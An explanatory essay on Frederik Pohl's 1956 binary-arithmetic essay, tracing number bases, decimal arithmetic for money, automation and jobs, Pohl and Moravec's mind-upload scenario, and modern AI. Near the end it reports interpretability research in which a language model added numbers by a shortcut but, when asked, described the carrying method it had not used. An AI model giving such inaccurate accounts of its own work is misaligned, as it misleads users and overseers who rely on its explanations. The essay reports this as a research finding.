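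Some programmers in the 1950s did learn binary, as Pohl hoped his readers would. Howard's *Programming Manual for Model 102-A*, written for National Cash Register's training department, covers binary and octal arithmetic and conversion between binary and decimal before it describes the machine's memory. Octal suited early binary computers with 36-bit numbers, because 36 bits split evenly into twelve octal digits.

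Hexadecimal took over from octal after manufacturers settled on the byte, a unit of eight bits. In April 2025 Gabriel Egan asked the Humanist Discussion Group (2025), a mailing list for scholars who use computers, whether he should teach students octal or hexadecimal as a shorthand for binary. Norman Gray recommended hexadecimal because two characters fill a byte exactly, while octal splits it into groups of three, three and two bits.

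People have also invented number words for hexadecimal. The Swedish-American engineer John Nystrom published a complete base-16 system in 1862, a century before Pohl's second essay. He called zero "noll", sixteen "ton" and 256 "san", and he wanted a day of sixteen hours and a year of sixteen months. The scheme that started the MetaFilter discussion turns the hexadecimal number DAF1 into "dickety-A bitey fleventy-one". One user objected that this takes ten syllables, while reading out the four characters takes four. Others suggested replacements, including "alf, brav, char, del, ek, fox" for the letters A to F, and "bake", from "baker's dozen", for thirteen. Programmers usually just read out the characters.

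In the same discussion, a user called overyield described deciding as a graduate student to do everything in hexadecimal, inventing a way of saying the numbers, and memorizing the addition and multiplication tables. The plan failed because overyield couldn't handle scientific notation in hexadecimal without a machine. Afterward, overyield concluded that a base is a compromise between short numbers and a small multiplication table. Binary needs a table of only four entries, while decimal needs 100 and hexadecimal 256. A University of Houston page on number systems cites the larger table as a reason base 16 would be unruly for people. Pohl emphasized how little there is to memorize in binary, but binary numbers are longer.

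### Decimal arithmetic in binary computers

Computers never stopped using decimal entirely. IBM's System/360 had separate instructions for decimal arithmetic, and according to doc.surf, microprocessors with similar instructions became common in calculators and cash registers during the 1970s.

The main reason today is money. A tenth never ends when written in binary, so a computer has to cut it off. Adding 0.1 ten times in the usual 64-bit binary format gives 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. The error is tiny, but an accountant who checks the sum by hand will get a different answer, and a test for whether a bill has reached exactly one dollar will fail.

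Programmers can avoid this by counting in whole cents or by using decimal arithmetic. IEEE 754, the international standard for how computers handle fractions, added decimal formats in 2008 and kept them in its 2019 revision. Databases and programming languages common in business also offer decimal numbers. Most of them run on binary processors, which take extra steps so their answers match the ones people get in decimal.

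## What did Pohl say machines could do, and what would they do to people?

In the 1956 essay, Pohl treats computers as fast, tireless workers that follow simple steps. He neither suggests that they might think nor warns of what would follow if they did. Ten years later he was writing about the jobs automation might eliminate, and in 1993 he and a roboticist argued that a computer could hold a human mind.

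### UNIVAC and Ivan

Pohl says people would take on the large job of translating the world's numbers into binary because machines "aren't any smarter than Russian peasants". He explains that neither UNIVAC nor a peasant he calls Ivan went to grade school, and both are bad at decimal multiplication, so they use steps that require no multiplication table.

The idea behind this joke is sound. Halving and doubling breaks multiplication into steps so small that the person doing them needn't understand why they work. Ivan only has to halve, double, tell odd from even and add, and a machine can do each of those with switches. UNIVAC worked in decimal, so it didn't multiply this way, but it too followed fixed steps that its designers had worked out. Its advantage was speed, at about 1,900 additions or 465 multiplications a second.

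In comparing Ivan with UNIVAC, Pohl confuses following a method with inventing one. He calls Ivan clever for managing without the multiplication table, but the clever part was inventing halving and doubling. Carrying out that method mostly takes patience, and UNIVAC only carried out methods without inventing any.

Pohl also says that machines "do not have the capacity for boredom". He admits that binary arithmetic is so easy that it gets boring, and says that people have two good ways to get boring work done. They can give it to machines or practice it until it becomes a mechanical routine. He recommends practice to his readers, whom he describes as "borable" and prone to error.

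Pohl was right that UNIVAC would treat the last insurance policy in a file exactly as it treated the first. But a machine can make mistakes without getting bored. Any of UNIVAC's roughly 5,000 vacuum tubes could fail, so its designers built much of the arithmetic circuitry twice and had the machine stop if the two copies gave different results.

Giving dull work to machines can also create more dull work for people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation often leaves people watching a machine for rare faults. Even a motivated person can't keep up that kind of attention for much more than half an hour.

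Some computers were already doing more than arithmetic when the essay appeared. In August 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist found its first proof on JOHNNIAC, the RAND Corporation's binary machine. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had designed the program to search for proofs in logic. It later proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Each step was as simple as one of Ivan's, but its designers had not specified which steps would lead to a given theorem. Pohl's remark was fair to UNIVAC doing sums, but even then it was doubtful as a statement about machines in general.

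### Jobs

In 1956 Pohl saw no drawback in machines taking over dull work. He thought his readers had better things to do than arithmetic, though clerks who did arithmetic for a living might have felt differently.

Pohl wrote about what machines would do to people in "Where the Jobs Go", an editorial in *Galaxy* for April 1966, two months before *Digits and Dastards* came out. According to The Past Presented's *Technology, Work, and The Future II*, he wrote it during the New York transit strike of January 1966, which stopped the city's buses and subways. The strike led him to consider how automation and information technology might shrink or eliminate existing occupations. He may have written about the subject before, judging by the title of a June 1964 editorial listed in Author Wars' *All We Unemployed*.

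Americans were arguing about automation at the time. In March 1964 a group of economists, scientists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce plenty with very little human labor, and called for a guaranteed income. A federal commission disagreed in February 1966, when unemployment was below 4 percent. It concluded that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general. Both sides accepted that some occupations would disappear, which was Pohl's subject.

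### The car and the traffic jam

Pohl's best-known remark about technology is that a good science fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Dave Rupert used the remark as the title of an October 2017 blog post, in which he argues that technologists should foresee the problems their products will create. Rupert gives no source for the remark, and neither does Goodreads' *Frederik Pohl > Quotes* page, where users add quotations that the site doesn't check.

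Other writers made the same point. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, quotes a 1953 essay in which Isaac Asimov wrote that in 1880 it was easy to predict the automobile but very hard to predict a traffic problem. Robert Heinlein observed in 1966 that no writer he knew of had foreseen what cars would do to courtship. Pohl had been Asimov's agent and could have picked up the idea from him, but it was also common among people who thought about science fiction. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, applied it to computers in the same month Pohl published his second binary essay. She thought science fiction was more valuable for its concern with the social and moral side of inventions than for its pictures of future machines.

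Pohl held this view, whether or not the wording is his. In a lecture from the 1970s, *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, he said the genre could show the side effects of existing trends. He imagined an analyst from the RAND Corporation and a science fiction writer listening to the Sermon on the Mount. The analyst, with luck, might foresee St. Peter's Basilica and perhaps the Crusades, but only the writer would foresee the Spanish Inquisition or Thursday night bingo at the local church.

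Pohl also argued in the lecture that a perfect prediction would be useless. If a fortune-teller says that a truck will kill you as you leave her shop, the warning helps only if you can avoid the truck, which would make her prediction wrong. He thought the best science fiction worked like a dentist who says you will lose a tooth but leaves out the words "if I don't fill it".

Pohl used his own novel *The Space Merchants* as a test case. Its main warning was that advertising would come to control nearly everything people did, and he admitted that this hadn't happened. But the background had come true, at least in part. He and Kornbluth had given their characters face filters to keep out polluted air, and he had since seen people wearing them in Tokyo and London.

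The 1956 essay does badly by these standards. Pohl told readers that binary was not really open to argument, because the computers had already outvoted the humans. Nobody can act on that prediction, and he later called predictions of that kind useless. He also got the side effect wrong, since ordinary people never had to learn binary.

### A mind in a computer

Pohl took a very different view of machines in *Souls in Silicon*, an article for the magazine *Omni* written with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Pohl and Moravec (1993) describe a patient of nearly 90 who has six months to live and decides to move into a computer. They set the story 20 to 50 years ahead, between 2013 and 2043.

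The operation begins at the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. Computer specialists slide a very fine comb into it. The comb has 100,000 tines with 100,000 connections each, or ten billion in all, which allows twenty for each of the half billion fibers that Pohl and Moravec say the bundle contains.

At first the computer only passes signals between the two halves and records them. From these recordings it gradually builds a model of what goes on in the brain. Once the model is nearly complete, the computer starts to add its own signals and takes over the brain's functions as they fail. The model keeps running after the brain dies.

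Moravec had already described this method in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Pohl had been writing fiction about stored minds for years. The narrator of his Heechee novels dies and lives on inside a computer. In the 1970s lecture, Pohl also praised Cordwainer Smith's stories about machines imprinted with human personalities.

The plan depended on two forecasts, one of which was that computers would become powerful enough. Pohl and Moravec rated a typical computer of the time at about the level of a housefly, but they pointed out that computing had improved a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. That is about twenty doublings, or one every two years. If the trend continued, they expected computers to match the human brain, with its 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, early in the next century.

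This forecast has held up well. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second. A Japanese supercomputer, the Earth Simulator, passed that figure in 2002. Some later estimates for the brain are ten thousand times higher, and the fastest supercomputers had passed those too by 2022.

The other forecast was that engineers would find a way to connect a brain to a computer in such detail. Pohl and Moravec acknowledged that important parts of the brain, such as the brainstem and cerebellum, have no direct link to the corpus callosum. They also acknowledged that nerve signals are partly chemical, so wires alone would not be enough, and nobody could say what would be. They still thought it "a good gambling bet" that something like the operation would exist within a few computer generations. Neuralink's first implant in a person's brain, in January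 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, about one for every ten million connections on the imaginary comb.

Pohl and Moravec say that if the operation worked, the patient would live on in the computer, because it would have all the patient's memories, likes and worries. They expect readers to object that a mind without a body isn't really alive, and reply with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He couldn't feed himself and spoke through a synthesizer, yet nobody doubted that he was alive or that he was still Hawking.

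Hawking's example shows that a person can lose almost all use of the body and remain the same person, but he still had his brain, so it doesn't show that a person could remain the same without one. At one point in the story, the brain and a nearly complete model of it exist together. If the model could run alone then, there would seem to be two patients, and one would still die. The gradual takeover makes this less obvious because there is no moment when a copy replaces the original. Whether a gradual takeover preserves the person depends on whether being the same person requires the same brain or only continuous memory and character, and philosophers disagree about that.

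Pohl and Moravec are cheerful about life in the machine. The stored patient never sleeps, thinks far faster than before and can visit a simulated Paris. The patient can also recall the batting average of every Mets catcher since 1960, although the team didn't exist until 1962. Living colleagues now seem a little slow and dull to the patient. A machine that holds a human mind can therefore be bored, whereas in 1956 Pohl had valued machines because they couldn't be.

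They mention a few drawbacks. Extra senses might be distressing, and somebody has to keep paying the electricity bill. But they say the stored patient is better at the job than any living person could be, and that the company has dropped its retirement rule for stored minds. They don't consider what this would mean for living employees, although Pohl had written in 1966 about vanishing occupations.

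### Ivan and today's AI

Today's AI systems still run on simple steps. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, runs on chips that mostly multiply and add binary numbers. Given the model's numbers on paper and an enormous amount of time, Ivan could do the same calculations by hand. Unlike with UNIVAC, no engineer worked out how the model solves a particular problem. The method developed during training, and researchers have to study the model to discover it.

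Addition is a good example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A child at school, or UNIVAC, adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. The model instead did two calculations in parallel. One gave a total of roughly 92. The other used only the 6 and the 9 to find that the answer must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

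This shortcut is less dependable than carrying, because it works only if the estimate is within five of the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the sum, its output described the carrying method taught in schools instead of the shortcut it had used. Pohl's picture of a machine working through steps that somebody gave it doesn't fit a system like this, even for a two-digit sum.

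AI systems can now also do the part of the work that Pohl admired Ivan for. Much of the calculation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the limit to be 2.

That search ended in late 2026, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI published a faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. On November 24 the company released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The November paper adds the lower bound, which rules out any smaller exponent, and the exponent has been formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. For tables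 a thousand numbers wide, *n*³ is a billion and *n* to the power 9/4 is about 5.6 million, although the real saving depends on overheads that the exponent leaves out. Ivan had a clever way to multiply but didn't know why it worked, whereas here the machine produced the proof.

Giving dull work to machines, as Pohl advised, can also create delays elsewhere. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In 1993, Pohl and Moravec likewise credited computers with speeding up science by making scientists effectively smarter. But about 41 percent of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as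 AI makes some stages of research easier, the delays move to later ones, such as testing and checking.
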